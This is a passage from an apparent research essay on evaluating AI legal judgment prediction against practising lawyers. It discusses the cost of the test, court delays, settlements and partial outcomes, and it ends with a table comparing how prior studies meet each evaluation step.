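The obvious objection to this test is that it takes too much of lawyers' time. With 300 cases, three lawyers per case and two hours per reading, the predictions take 1,800 hours. Five raters spending half an hour on each of 100 pairs of explanations add 250 hours. The total is about one lawyer's working year, which is a lot for a university team but very little for a company selling a prediction tool. Hu and colleagues note that detailed expert marking is hard to extend to large datasets, but 100 well-marked pairs are more useful than 3,000 similarity scores.

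Courts are slow, so the model may be out of date by the time they rule. The researchers can store the files and add each new model as it appears, provided it makes its prediction before the ruling, without asking the lawyers to predict again. Using a busy court such as the First Circuit would also shorten the wait for enough rulings. But a sample of 300 of its appeals would contain only about 43 reversals, so the researchers would need to report macro-F1 and the Brier score alongside accuracy, and probably use more than one court.

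Many cases settle and never get a ruling, and no test design can remove this limit. Researchers can ask for the probability of success if the court rules, publish how many cases dropped out, and apply their conclusions only to disputes that reach judgment. They could also ask the models and the lawyers to predict settlement, which clients care about, but that would be a separate test.

Partial wins are easier to handle, because the plan can list "partly allowed" as an outcome or score each claim in the appeal separately. Lawyers and models should see the same list of outcomes, since lawyers' probabilities change with how finely the outcomes are divided.

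A harder objection is that prediction is a small part of a lawyer's job. Medvedeva and McBride stress that lawyers also help to develop the law. Passing every step of this test would show that a model predicts and explains one court's decisions about as well as the lawyers who took part, but not that it can advise a client or question a witness.

### How the existing studies compare

The table covers the main studies that predicted rulings, rated explanations or used invented cases. "Partly" means a study met a step for some of its material or in a weaker form, and a dash means the step doesn't apply. None of the studies that compared model predictions with lawyers' predictions set a non-inferiority margin.

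| Study | Rulings later than the model's training | Same pre-decision papers for people and models | Experienced practitioners | 260 or more shared cases | Probabilities or confidence checked | Blind comparison with experts' explanations | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, India | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| de Menezes-Neto and Clementino, Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | No |
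| Semo and colleagues, US class actions | Unclear | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | – | No |
| Xie and colleagues, UK tribunals | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | – | No |
| Vats and colleagues, India | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nigam and colleagues, PredEx | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction*, India | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Vichara*, India | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
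| Stiglitz, US Supreme Court | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | – | No |
| Stillwell and Harrington, US Supreme Court | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | – | No |
| Posner and Saran, invented cases | – | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Salinas and colleagues, contract law questions | – | – | Partly | – | – | Yes | No |
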